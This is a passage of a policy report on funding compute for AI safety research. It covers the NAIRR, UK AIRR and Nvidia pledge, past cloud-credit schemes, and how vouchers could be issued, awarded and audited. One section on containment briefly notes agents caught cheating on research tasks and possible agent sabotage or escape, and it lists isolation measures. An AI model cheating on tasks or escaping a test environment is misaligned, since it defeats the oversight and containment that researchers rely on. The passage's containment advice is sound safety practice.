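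AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Applicants don't need a university post, since Gateway accepts researchers from industry and other British organisations. But only research organisations can use Gateway for fundamental research, and the guidance describes no route for people without an organisation.

The American NAIRR matches applicants with computers and services that government agencies and companies contribute, rather than running one or two clusters of its own. It started as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to end in January 2026, GovExec (2026) reports. In September NSF, the US National Science Foundation, announced an operations centre that will help to make it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award for the centre at $35 million over five years and reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams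 and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years.

The new money pays for operations, management and coordination, but not for infrastructure purchases or direct research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The NAIRR will therefore still depend on federal clusters and corporate donations for computing power. By mid-2025, NSF had invested $30 million in the pilot, and companies were contributing another $80 million a year in kind, according to UIDP, a network of universities and companies.

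Researchers can request more kinds of compute from the NAIRR than from any of the other programmes. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-generation chips, as well as older and more unusual hardware. The NAIRR shares some of its systems with other programmes. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park offered cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to models.

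Donated services can become unavailable, though. NSF said AWS had pledged credits for at least 20 research projects, but by September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of AWS, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

A researcher seeking a full allocation writes a proposal of up to three pages with a detailed estimate of the compute she needs. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a monthly cycle, and a committee with members from every provider matches successful proposals to resources. Applicants hear within three months, wait another one to three weeks for access, and have 12 months to finish the work. A smaller start-up request gets an answer within two weeks, but it covers only one resource for up to three months.

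The pilot set no limit on how much researchers could request, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One of the sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent is for 50,000 GPU-hours and 25,000 hours on another type of chip. Another is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens over a year, sixteen times the maximum grant under OpenAI's own programme. The committee can still reduce a request or move it to another resource.

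The call was still open in July 2026. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups with federal grants among the eligible American institutions. Applicants must use an institutional email address, and reviewers won't consider requests from a Gmail account. Staff at a safety non-profit can therefore apply, but someone who works alone on a small grant can't.

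US-based researchers can also apply to ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on some of the same clusters. According to ACCESS, it accepts work in any field from researchers and educators at graduate-student level or above, regardless of who funds them. Allen and Taufer note that NSF's current award for the programme ends in 2027, so its future is uncertain too.

### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

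On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This is the largest commitment made specifically for safety research, but also the least settled. It averages $50 million a year, more than the Alignment Project's entire £27 million.

Nvidia says most of the compute will go to the wider British safety and security research community. The rest will support two research laboratories, one led by the University of Oxford and the other by University College London, and work at Imperial College London. Planned topics include secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. Some of the research will use Nvidia's software for running agents safely.

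Nvidia will pay for the computing time through its British cloud partners, companies that rent out its chips from data centres in the UK. The partners, technical design and commercial terms are still to be agreed. Nvidia did not say who will select the projects, when applications will open, or whether researchers without an institution can apply. CNA's report on the day of the announcement gave no further detail on these points.

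Nvidia has put a dollar value on its donation but hasn't published the hourly price behind it, so it's hard to tell how much computing it has promised. At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million would buy 25 million GPU-hours a year, enough to keep about 2,850 chips running continuously. At $4, it would buy half as much. An independent allocator would have to negotiate the price, or at least know it, to convert the pledge into a definite number of hours.

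The scheme will resemble a voucher restricted to one brand of chip if researchers can choose among several cloud partners, but it will work more like an allocation if Nvidia or the government assigns each project to a partner. Either way, it could relieve the shortage of compute for large experiments on open-weight models. It would not pay for API access to a closed model unless the final terms allow that.

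### Choice, independence and eligibility

The table compares these programmes on three criteria. Users can choose the provider if they can take their support to a different supplier. A payer is independent if it has no commercial stake in the AI products that safety researchers study. The last column shows whether people outside universities, including non-profit staff, can apply, and notes where they need an organisation of some kind.

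| Programme | Can the user choose the provider? | Is the payer independent of the firms studied? | Can someone without a university post apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | No, OpenAI only | No | Yes, through a research organisation or non-profit |
| Tinker safety grants | No, Tinker only | No | Yes, including individuals; the 2026 deadline has passed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not for API credits; unclear for other compute | No | Yes; the 2026 deadline has passed |
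| Anthropic Fellows Program | Unclear | No | Apparently; the 2026 cohorts have started |
| Alignment Project | In part: cash can go to any supplier, credits cannot | No, companies are among the funders | Yes, including independent teams; now closed |
| BlueDot rapid grants | Apparently | Apparently | Yes |
| CAIS cluster | No | Yes | Only with a Schmidt Sciences grant, if at all |
| UK AIRR | No, two public clusters | Yes | Yes, through a British organisation |
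| NAIRR | In part: users state a preference, a committee decides | Yes for federal clusters, no for donated services | Yes, through an eligible American organisation |
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Undecided, and only among Nvidia's partners | No | Undecided |

None of the larger programmes passes all three tests, though the NAIRR comes closest. An employee of an American safety non-profit can request time on a federal cluster that no AI company pays for, and can say which one she prefers. But once the committee has matched her project to a cluster, she can't move her hours to another if the queue is long or the chips don't suit her code. She would have to ask for a new allocation.

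BlueDot's grants seem to pass because they have paid for both rented compute and API use, BlueDot sells neither, and recipients don't need a university post. A firmer answer on independence would require a list of BlueDot's donors. The grants are cash for small projects rather than vouchers, and any philanthropic grant that a researcher may spend on compute could pass too.

The biggest gap is in tests of closed flagship models, which public clusters can't run. The free API access described here comes mostly from the developers, either directly or through the NAIRR and the Alignment Project. BlueDot can pay for such tests with money from outside the industry, but its 77 grants combined would barely cover two of Epoch AI's $20,400 runs on the Erdős problems.

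## How a voucher is issued, spent and paid

The process for a compute voucher starts with an application and an award. A provider is then chosen and a new account opened, followed by months of metered use and bills. The process ends with an expiry date and a final report. American science agencies have often left the buying and billing to a broker, which holds the money, deals with the providers and pays them. The closest precedent for the whole process is a pilot that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, began in 2016.

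### The NIH Commons Credits pilot

NIH wanted biomedical researchers to share data and software on a group of clouds it named the Commons. Few researchers had access to a cloud, so NIH designed "dollar-denominated vouchers" that they could spend with the provider of their choice. It expected researchers to use the vouchers carefully and providers to compete for them on price and service.

The pilot had up to $6 million to give out. According to NIH's *Need cloud for your research?* (2016), requests would not typically exceed $50,000, so the money could pay for 120 awards of that size. Applicants wrote less than two pages and could expect their credits about eight weeks after a round opened. The first round ran from 9 December to 9 January, so someone who applied on the last day could expect to wait less than four weeks. NIH planned three rounds before the summer of 2017. In return, recipients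 had to give feedback on the scheme and pledge to share at least one dataset, tool or similar product.

NIH could keep the form short partly because it already knew the applicants. NIH (2016) asked for applications that complemented an existing NIH grant. Independent safety researchers often have no earlier grant from the voucher issuer, so the issuer would have to check more about them or accept more risk.

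Cloud companies had to be "conformant" to join, which meant meeting NIH's requirements for capacity, networking, security and user login, among other things (NIH, 2016). Providers certified themselves and then had their claims reviewed, which is quicker than a full audit but easier to cheat.

The first instructions made it hard for resellers, companies whose services run on someone else's cloud, to join. Both the reseller and the underlying cloud company had to apply and sign an agreement with MITRE, the non-profit that NIH had chosen as its broker, so a small firm couldn't join unless a much larger one did too. In August 2016, NIH let resellers certify themselves and document the capacity they relied on instead (NIH, 2016). An issuer of compute vouchers would need a similar rule, because some companies that rent out chips or host open-weight models don't own the hardware.

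NIH also twice changed how it would pay providers. Originally, providers would bill the broker for services used, up to the value of the credits, according to a report at the time in Route Fifty, an American news site about government. Under later documents, providers would instead be reimbursed from money held in escrow at a bank. After taking legal advice, NIH dropped the escrow account and had MITRE buy computing in advance, up to the approved amount. Providers would then deduct each researcher's usage from what MITRE had bought.

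A broker who buys computing in advance protects a small provider from late payment but limits the researcher's choice of provider. Once the broker has bought $50,000 of computing from one company, the researcher's voucher is much like a credit from that company, unless the company agrees to refund what she hasn't used. The broker could preserve more of her choice by buying in instalments of, say, $10,000.

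NIH doesn't appear to have published how many researchers used the credits, how much they spent or which providers they chose. In February 2016, FCW (2016), a government technology magazine, reported that market research suggested there would be three to five providers within three months of launch, but no public count seems to confirm this. NIH also planned to hire outside experts to judge whether the model made better use of its money, but no such evaluation seems to have appeared. *Opportunities and Challenges in Democratizing Immunology Datasets*, a 2021 paper, describes the credits model as becoming popular, which is hard to assess without take-up figures.

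By late 2017 NIH had moved on to a larger Data Commons pilot, with 12 awardees and an estimated budget of $55.5 million over four fiscal years. Route Fifty's *NIH launches Data Commons pilot* (2017) reports that MITRE would help analyse usage, costs and alternative business models. The credits pilot provides a detailed design for a voucher scheme, but there is no known evidence that its vouchers lowered prices or led to more research.

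### CloudBank and STRIDES

CloudBank is the closest American scheme to a compute voucher. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with NSF funding, and its second version started in April 2025 with $20 million. Researchers apply through ACCESS or the NAIRR and receive an award in dollars. According to ACCESS's *CloudBank*, they can spend it with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and can add a provider after the project starts. This gives them more freedom than a voucher that the broker has already spent with one company. However, none of the four specializes in renting GPUs, so researchers can't look for a lower price at firms that do.

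ACCESS's *CloudBank Cloud Resource Provider* listed the service as "pre-production" and open only to early users. ACCESS planned to open it to everyone in December, but the page doesn't give the year. The number of awards and the broker's fee don't seem to be public. Because NSF funds the project directly, the administrative costs may never appear on a researcher's bill.

NIH's later scheme, STRIDES, gives researchers a discount instead of a voucher. They pay for cloud computing from their own NIH grants, at prices NIH has negotiated with the cloud companies. The resellers Four Points Technology and Carahsoft handle the bills for AWS and Google Cloud respectively. *Cloud Computing Options for NIH Grant Funded Research*, from Yale University's IT department, gives the terms through Four Points as 9% off AWS's list prices, with no markup. AWS also waives charges for moving data out of its cloud,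 up to 15% of the monthly bill.

Yale lists the same discount and the same waiver for AWS accounts that its IT department pays for directly. The reseller's terms may therefore be no better than those a large university already has. A four-person non-profit has much less bargaining power, so a discount of this size could be worth having.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that STRIDES supported more than 2,700 institutions and 300,000 people. It gives no spending figures, and the totals may include people who could use the discount but rarely did.

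According to NIH guidance, universities can also charge overhead on cloud bills under STRIDES, depending on their own policies. At a 50% overhead rate, a $50,000 budget that had to cover overhead would buy only about $33,300 of computing. If a broker pays the provider directly, the money never enters the university's accounts, so the issuer can more easily rule out overhead.

### Application and award

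Suppose a researcher at a small non-profit applies for a $50,000 voucher from a philanthropy. She wants to use four open-weight models to repeat the interpretability study described earlier. Including failed runs, the work would take 14,800 GPU-hours, or $29,600 at $2 an hour. She submits a research plan, a cost estimate and proof of her identity. The issuer judges the research, and the broker checks whether the estimate is realistic.

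The estimate is the part most likely to be wrong. *Cloud computing applications for biomedical science*, a 2018 paper, warns that costs are hard to predict without a point of reference. BioData Catalyst, a cloud platform for biomedical data, deals with this by offering new non-commercial users $500 in credits, which it suggests using to run an analysis on a small sample and work out the cost of the full version. A voucher issuer could do the same. At $2 an hour, $500 pays for 250 GPU-hours, enough to time the code before anyone commits to the other $49,500.

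The issuer also has to choose between money and GPU-hours as the unit. NIH and CloudBank both chose money, which can pay for storage and API access as well as chips. A dollar budget gives a researcher a reason to look for low prices, but she bears the loss if prices rise. FCW noted that NIH's model assumed prices would stay stable or fall. If the voucher is in GPU-hours, the issuer bears that loss and needs a reserve to cover it. The issuer also has to set exchange rates between chips, or everyone will ask for the fastest.

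None of the three American schemes appears to have published a broker's fee, so this example assumes 5% of the award. On a $50,000 award, the broker takes $2,500 and leaves $47,500 for computing. If the broker can negotiate a 9% discount, the researcher still comes out ahead, because she loses nothing overall as long as the percentage discount is at least as large as the percentage fee. The issuer could instead pay the fee on top, which keeps the full $50,000 for research but raises the cost of the award to $52,500.

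A percentage fee works badly for small awards. Five per cent of a $300 voucher is $15, which would hardly cover checking an applicant's identity, let alone opening an account and answering questions. The issuer would have to fund that work separately. If the broker takes its percentage from spending instead of from the award, it also earns more when researchers waste money.

### Choosing a provider and opening an account

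The researcher now compares the approved providers and picks one. The broker confirms that the award covers the service she wants, and the provider checks her identity and opens an account. These steps can be slow. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, found that identity checks and login arrangements had created bottlenecks in federal cloud programmes. Understaffed or underfunded offices were slow to activate accounts and fix problems afterwards. Agencies also lacked clear guidance on which services their researchers were allowed to use.

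The council based these findings on agencies' experience and on discussions that included Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It reports no waiting times or failure rates, so it is unclear which problem caused the most delay. Problems like these could cancel out the time saved by an eight-week award process. CloudBank avoids some of them by opening accounts automatically and letting researchers log in with their existing ACCESS credentials.

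Under STRIDES, the researcher's institution usually signs the contract, and NIH is not a party to it, according to Internet2's *NIH STRIDES Q&A* (2020). At Yale, the researcher creates a purchase order for Four Points. The university's cloud team then opens an account under Four Points' contract with AWS and meets the researcher to hand it over, according to Yale ITS. Even researchers at a university can have trouble getting an account, because some universities won't issue a purchase order without a formal quote and some resellers won't give one.

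A researcher working alone has no purchasing office or cloud team, so the broker could sign with the providers itself and give each researcher a login under its contract. It would then be liable if she overspent or misused the account, and would probably want a hard spending limit. Alternatively, a non-profit could act as her fiscal sponsor, signing for the award and managing it, usually for its own fee. She could also sign directly with the provider, but she might be personally responsible for any bill above the voucher's value.

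### Metered use and overspending

Once the account works, the researcher chooses which machines to start, and the provider meters their cost. *MorphoCloud* (2025) points out that commercial clouds charge for every minute a machine is on, even if no one is using it. If she leaves eight chips running idle from Friday evening to Monday morning, she pays for 480 GPU-hours, or $960.

The National Science and Technology Council complains that researchers can easily use up their credits through incorrect settings. NIH's STRIDES guidance states that cloud providers' alerts will not by themselves prevent accidental overspending. *Cloud-based large-scale curation of medical imaging data using AI segmentation*, a 2024 paper on processing lung scans, reports that commercial clouds at the time had no way to stop a user's spending at a chosen budget, and that alerts could arrive late.

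So a $5,000 balance doesn't necessarily limit the bill to $5,000. Had the researcher left 64 chips on over that weekend, she would have run up $7,680, which is $2,680 more than her balance. In the Commons Credits pilot, NIH refused to pay for anything above the approved amount, so the researcher, her institution or the provider would have had to cover the excess.

The safest rule would require providers to offer automatic shutdown before joining the approved list. Those that couldn't would have to cover the excess. The shutdown should stop the machines but keep the stored files for some weeks, so that a billing mistake doesn't destroy the experiment. NIH's *STRIDES FAQs* describes how Carahsoft already sets budgets and alerts for Google Cloud users based on their prepaid allocation or funding cap, but someone still has to read the alert in time.

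Storage can cost as much as a large experiment. The recorded activity from one model in the interpretability study fills about 100 terabytes. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte a month, keeping it for five months costs $10,000, as much as 5,000 GPU-hours. Providers may also let customers upload data for free but charge heavily for downloads. At an illustrative $80 per terabyte, copying 20 terabytes of results to the non-profit's own disks costs $1,600.

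Download charges can also discourage a researcher from leaving her first provider. Moving all 100 terabytes would cost $8,000. If a competitor offered chips at $1.50 an hour, she would have to use 16,000 GPU-hours there before the move paid for itself, which is more than her whole project needs. An issuer that wants providers to keep competing after a researcher has chosen one could require them to waive these charges for voucher holders. Yale's AWS terms would not be enough, because they cap the waiver at 15% of the monthly bill, which is a few hundred dollars in a month when she pays for little except storage.

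Many of these mistakes come from inexperience, and the National Science and Technology Council calls a shortage of cloud skills a critical limit on federal programmes. It recommends dedicated teams to train users and check whether the resources they request suit the research. Training also needs a steady budget. At NIH, 1,388 staff used Coursera's online courses in fiscal 2025, until a delayed contract paused the courses that September.

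Researchers need these skills even when computing is free. Jetstream2, a public research cloud available through ACCESS, costs American researchers nothing, but they have to set up and manage their own machines. *MorphoCloud* describes a service that does this for biologists who study the shapes of organisms, so they can start a ready-made machine with one click. A broker could prepare similar machines for common safety experiments, with the usual software installed and a timer that switches off idle chips.

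### Bills, expiry and the final report

Each month the provider sends an invoice with its meter readings. Under STRIDES at Yale, the invoice goes to the researcher's department, which pays it against the purchase order. Four Points also reports to NIH which services were used and what they cost. With a voucher, the broker would receive the invoice, compare it with the award and pay it. Public issuers may find even this difficult. The National Science and Technology Council reports that variable charges complicate federal procurement, and that agencies are unsure which categories of public money can buy which kinds of computing.

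By the end of the year, the researcher's account looks like this:

| Item | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Award | | $50,000 |
| Broker's fee, 5% | $2,500 | $47,500 |
| Research runs, 14,800 GPU-hours | $29,600 | $17,900 |
| Chips left idle for a weekend, 480 GPU-hours | $960 | $16,940 |
| Storage, 100 terabytes for five months | $10,000 | $6,940 |
| Downloads, 20 terabytes | $1,600 | $5,340 |

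She spent only 59% of the award on research runs. Storage cost four times as much as the broker's fee. A 9% discount on everything except the fee would have saved her about $3,800, which is more than the fee.

The issuer has to decide what happens to the remaining $5,340. An expiry date lets the broker close accounts and return unused money to the issuer, which can give it to someone else. But a strict date also encourages the researcher to use up the last 2,670 GPU-hours even if she has nothing useful to run. Letting her carry the balance over for three months if she has a specific experiment left gives her less reason to waste it. A government body may be unable to allow this if its own budget lapses at the end of the fiscal year. The voucher's year should start when her account works, so that a slow identity check doesn't shorten the research.

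If the broker bought all the computing in advance, the provider holds the unused balance. The issuer gets it back only if the contract requires a refund, so the refund terms have to be settled before the broker pays.

Stored data is a harder problem because it keeps costing money after the project ends. When NIH designed its credits, it said the model's most significant disadvantage was that data might disappear from the Commons if NIH stopped paying for it. STRIDES has the same problem. When a grant runs out, researchers can move their data to an NIH repository, which covers the cost, or keep it on Google Cloud at full price. The interpretability researcher would pay $2,000 a month to keep her 100 terabytes. She could instead delete the recordings and keep the code that produced them, if the voucher leaves her enough time to check that the code still works.

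The researcher's final report should describe what she did, including experiments that failed, and say where others can find the results. The broker can report from its own records how many days passed between her application and her first job, which provider she chose, what she paid per GPU-hour and how much she left unspent. If the issuer publishes those figures for every award, outsiders can check whether researchers made use of their choice of provider and whether it saved them money, which nobody can do for the NIH pilot.

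## Who should receive vouchers, and whether they add research

A broker's records can show what researchers bought and what they paid, but not whether the scheme picked suitable people or whether those people would have done the same research without a voucher. Both depend largely on rules that the issuer sets before applications open.

### Who counts as independent

The simplest rule excludes employees of companies that develop AI models. A broker can check this from an employment contract, but the rule still allows vouchers for a professor who consults for a developer two days a week or a former employee who still owns shares. The issuer must also decide what counts as a developer. The Allen Institute for AI trains large models but is a non-profit, so the issuer may want to exclude only the staff of companies that sell models or access to them.

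A stricter rule could also exclude anyone who owns shares in a developer or has received more than, say, 20% of their research funding from one in the past two years. In a field this small, that would exclude many experienced people. Some of the 60 Alignment Project teams might be ineligible because OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund, even though a government institute selected the teams.

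Requiring a post at an institution, as the NAIRR does, admits some people who shouldn't qualify, such as a professor who consults, and excludes some who should, such as someone who lives on small philanthropic grants. An institution makes it easier to recover misspent money, but a fiscal sponsor can do that too.

It would be better for the issuer to judge conflicts of interest project by project. It could exclude current employees of AI developers and anyone whose contract lets a developer block publication, then ask everyone else to declare their income and shares. Shares in OpenAI are a serious conflict in a test of OpenAI's newest model, or of a competitor's, but a minor one in a study of a small open-weight model. If the issuer publishes the declarations, readers can judge borderline cases themselves. Ties to developers may still influence which topics a researcher chooses.

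### What counts as safety research

CAIS approves projects for its cluster one at a time. It lists preferred topics, such as making language models robust to hostile inputs and making their workings transparent, but considers others if the applicant can justify their effect on safety. Checking applications against a list of topics is quick, but the list leaves out problems nobody had noticed when the issuer wrote it, and applicants can relabel ordinary work to fit. Asking applicants which danger their project would reduce leaves more room for new ideas, but almost anyone can write a plausible answer.

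Even sincere safety work can make AI systems more capable. For example, to make models follow human intentions, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies now use it to make chatbots more useful and easier to sell. A public test of how well agents carry out long tasks can have a similar effect, because developers can train their models to do better on it.

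CAIS's rule against this spillover covers, among other things, gains in accuracy on typical tasks and in reasoning on typical problems. A strict reviewer could use it to reject valuable projects. For example, Anthropic tested a method for supervising a strong model with a weaker one, and measured success by how much of the strong model's performance the method recovered. That looks like capability research, but people will need some such method to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

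Reviewers could instead ask a researcher with a new training method to report its effect on both a safety measure, such as how often the model deceives users, and ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. If deception falls while the other scores barely change, the method probably improves safety specifically. If both improve, the researcher needs to explain why developers wouldn't have found the method anyway. These scores are available only after the work has started, so they are more useful for renewing a voucher than for awarding the first one.

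### Subsidies in a race between developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show how a subsidy meant to improve safety can reduce it. In their model, companies race to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance (P) and safety (S), with these results:

performance = B × Pᵝ

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × Sᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ

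B and A measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how quickly the results grow with more compute. The last exponent, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and every company suffers a loss if there is one.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. A company that doubles its spending on both performance and safety multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.84. A 90% chance of avoiding one would fall to 88%. To stay equally safe while doubling its performance compute, the company would have to multiply its safety compute by 2.8. Cheaper compute therefore makes the company more dangerous unless it shifts its budget towards safety, and doing so hurts its chances in the race.

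Jensen and colleagues call a company safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. They find that when one company is much more safety-conscious than its competitor, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more safety-conscious company is better than subsidising its competitor. But subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety.

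The paper explains the mechanism most clearly for a variant in which the companies disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Helping the careful company pushes its competitor to cut corners to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to make up for the damage. An extremely large subsidy instead leaves the competitors practically unable to compete, so the winner can concentrate on safety.

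These are numerical results for selected parameter values, and Jensen and colleagues say they are not strict mathematical proofs. The results also depend on how the model combines risks. If every company can cause a disaster independently, whether or not it wins, the result about much more careful companies no longer holds.

The warning doesn't apply directly to outside researchers, who aren't competing to sell models. A voucher for someone who tests other people's models gives no developer a lead that its competitors must respond to. Jensen and colleagues note that the warning would not apply to an agent who cared only about safety. It would apply if the issuer accepted start-ups that build competing models and describe themselves as careful. An issuer that excludes all such start-ups can avoid judging how careful each one is.

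Outside research can still affect the race indirectly, because companies read what researchers publish. The model's equations can be used to estimate this effect roughly, although Jensen and colleagues don't use them this way. If companies keep their compute budgets unchanged, their odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to A ÷ Bᶿ. With θ at 1.5, a published method that makes safety work 10% more productive and performance work 2% more productive improves the odds by about 7%. If it makes both 10% more productive, the odds get about 5% worse. Nobody can estimate these percentages precisely for a proposal, and companies would probably change their budgets in response. But a ban on every project with spillover into performance work would be too strict, because a large enough safety benefit can outweigh some spillover.

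### Choosing among qualified applicants

Expert review is the usual way to choose between eligible projects, and safety proposals need reviewers who can recognise a flawed experiment. But reviewers are much less reliable at ranking good proposals. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarises an Australian analysis of 2,705 grant applications, of which 620 won funding. The analysis estimated that 59% of the winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and that only 9% of all applications would have won every time.

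Most studies of whether review scores predict success cover only funded projects, so they can't show what the rejected applicants would have achieved. Wang avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which later appeared elsewhere. He compared several ways of picking a fixed number of them. Papers with the highest average review scores later received more citations than papers chosen by lottery. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as those chosen by lottery, within five percentile points.

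This is weak evidence about vouchers, because the papers were finished work and citations are a poor measure of safety value, but it does suggest caution about nomination, in which a trusted person picks recipients directly. Nomination is fast and can reach people who would never apply, and a nominator who has worked with a researcher knows more about her than a reviewer who has read one paper. But nominators tend to choose people they know. Wang cites more favourable evidence from ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors choose projects without a panel. The directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers, without significantly reducing short-term performance.

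Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, propose a lottery among the applications that reviewers judge to be the best. Several funders now set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this lets a proposal lose to a clearly weaker one. If the pass mark is six out of ten, an application that every reviewer scored nine has the same chance as one they all scored six. The issuer can fix this by funding the clear winners outright and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off.

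Lotteries may also change who applies. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Because the two shares rose by about the same amount, the increase in awards came mainly from the change in who applied. The trial had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

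A funder can also hold the lottery before peer review. In a German scheme, this order was associated with greater female representation and a lower estimated cost (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*). A voucher issuer that drew lots first would need to check only the winners for conflicts and hazards.

Reviewing applications for very small awards costs more than it saves. Suppose two reviewers each spend an hour on every application, at $100 an hour, and one application in four succeeds. Each award then costs $800 to review, which is 1.6% of a $50,000 voucher but more than the value of a $500 one. The issuer could automatically give a $500 voucher to anyone who proves their identity and signs a declaration about the project. Some vouchers would go to poor projects or to people who claim twice, but each mistake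 would cost only $500.

An issuer could therefore award vouchers of up to about $500 automatically, allocate vouchers in the tens of thousands of dollars by lottery after a basic quality check, and require full expert review for anything larger. It could set aside a small part of the budget for nominations, so that reviewers could compare the nominees' results with everyone else's.

### Checking use without exposing the research

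A voucher holder may have good reasons to keep her research private. She might have found an unpatched way around a model's safeguards, or be preparing a paper that criticises the company whose cloud she uses. The broker should therefore start with checks that reveal little about the research and look at it directly only when it has to.

| Check | What the checker sees | What it can catch | What it misses |
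|---|---|---|---|
| Billing categories | Spending on chips, storage and API access | Unapproved services, or bills far above the plan | The purpose of the work |
| Usage records | Login names, running times, number of chips | Shared accounts and idle machines | A commercial project that uses similar machines |
| Progress report | A short description and any public results | Work that has stopped or changed direction | A false description |
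| Confidential audit | Code, logs and some outputs | Work outside the approved project | Anything the researcher has deleted or moved |

The broker can run the first three checks on everyone and reserve audits for a random sample and for suspicious cases. If five of 100 voucher holders are misusing their compute and an auditor picks ten at random, she has a 42% chance of catching at least one. Audits this rare need a serious penalty to deter misuse. CAIS suspends people who use its cluster for unapproved work, sometimes permanently, and a voucher issuer could also demand repayment.

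The auditor should have no competing research or ties to the companies under study. She can inspect the files on the researcher's own machine without copying them, and tell the issuer only whether the work matched the approved project. If it did not, the researcher should have a chance to explain before the auditor discloses any details. Because research often changes direction for good reasons, the issuer could let researchers change their methods freely and require new approval only when a change makes the work more hazardous or takes it outside safety research.

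### Oversight and containment

A project's cost is a poor guide to its danger. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model to remove its safeguards might cost $300, while a harmless interpretability study could cost $100,000. GovAI suggested more review for larger amounts of compute, but the issuer should also ask whether a project will produce a model with dangerous skills, generate instructions for causing harm, or let an agent act outside the researcher's own machines. If so, a specialist should review the project before the award and agree with the researcher on who may hold any resulting model and what the researcher will publish.

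Agent tests need particular care because the agent can act on its own while nobody is watching. Chen and colleagues caught some agents cheating even on ordinary research tasks. Someone who deliberately tests for sabotage or escape should expect worse. The voucher's terms could require her to:

- run the agent on an isolated machine with no internet access, except to addresses she has approved;
- use fake accounts and copies of outside services, with no real passwords or payment details;
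- set limits on chips and spending that the agent has no permission to change;
- store logs where the agent can't edit them, and name someone who can stop every run at once;
- try to break out of the test environment herself before the first run;
- tell the broker, the provider and anyone affected within a day if an agent gets out.

A closed model makes isolation harder because it runs on its owner's servers while its tools run on the researcher's machine, so the two must communicate over the internet. The researcher can send that traffic through a separate program that connects only to the model's API and blocks everything else. Someone working alone may struggle to set this up safely. The broker could supply a tested environment, and should settle in advance who pays if an agent damages someone else's system.

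### Compute that researchers would have bought anyway

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without a subsidy. Suppose a team has set aside $30,000 for compute and receives a $20,000 voucher. The voucher acts like cash here because it frees $20,000 of the team's own money. If the team spends a quarter of any extra money on compute, it will buy $35,000 worth, only $5,000 more than planned. The other $15,000 will go to salaries, travel or other needs.

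A team with no compute budget has no compute spending for a voucher to free up. If it uses its whole voucher, it buys $20,000 more compute than before. Suppose a round of 100 such vouchers gives 60 to teams like the first and 40 to teams like the second. The issuer spends $2 million, and researchers buy $1.1 million of extra compute.

More compute may not lead to more research. About half of the CSET respondents would have hired people before buying more compute, and one team might get more done with another engineer than another team does with GPU-hours it doesn't know how to use. An issuer that wants more safety research should therefore count completed studies as well as GPU-hours.

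The issuer could support more research that would not otherwise happen by favouring applicants with small compute budgets, but applicants would then have a reason to understate how much they planned to spend on compute. Last year's bills are harder to fake, but a rule based only on past spending would penalise teams that had raised their own money and favour some that lacked the skill to use the voucher.

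### Two voucher lotteries

The best experimental evidence on whether vouchers lead to work that would not have happened otherwise comes from schemes for small businesses. One scheme, Creative Credits, ran in the Manchester area in 2009 and 2010 and gave 150 firms vouchers worth £4,000 each for services such as web design, marketing and video production. Each firm had to add at least £1,000 of its own. The organisers chose the winners by lottery from 672 eligible applicants and followed 301 of the losers for comparison.

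*Creating Innovation in Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) found that about eight in ten vouchers created a business relationship that would not otherwise have formed during the project period. The final report, *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013), gives the underlying figures: about 96% of applicants who won a voucher went ahead with their projects, compared with 12% of those who did not.

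The final report also asked what firms had achieved in the previous six months, first at six months after the projects ended and again at twelve:

| Outcome | Six months: losers | Six months: winners | Twelve months: losers | Twelve months: winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product or service | 55.9% | 72.4% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| Innovation new to the market | 23.0% | 35.9% | 32.6% | 40.2% |
| New process | 47.2% | 63.8% | 51.0% | 47.7% |
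| Average sales growth | 6.4% | 7.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% |

At six months, the three differences in innovation were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the difference in sales growth only at the looser 10% level. None was significant at twelve months, though that doesn't prove the benefits had disappeared. The gap in sales growth had widened, but with so few firms it could easily have been due to chance. Winners were no more likely than losers to keep working with creative businesses. Interviews suggested that some projects had been too much like one-off purchases, and Bakhshi and colleagues recommended giving firms more help in working with their suppliers.

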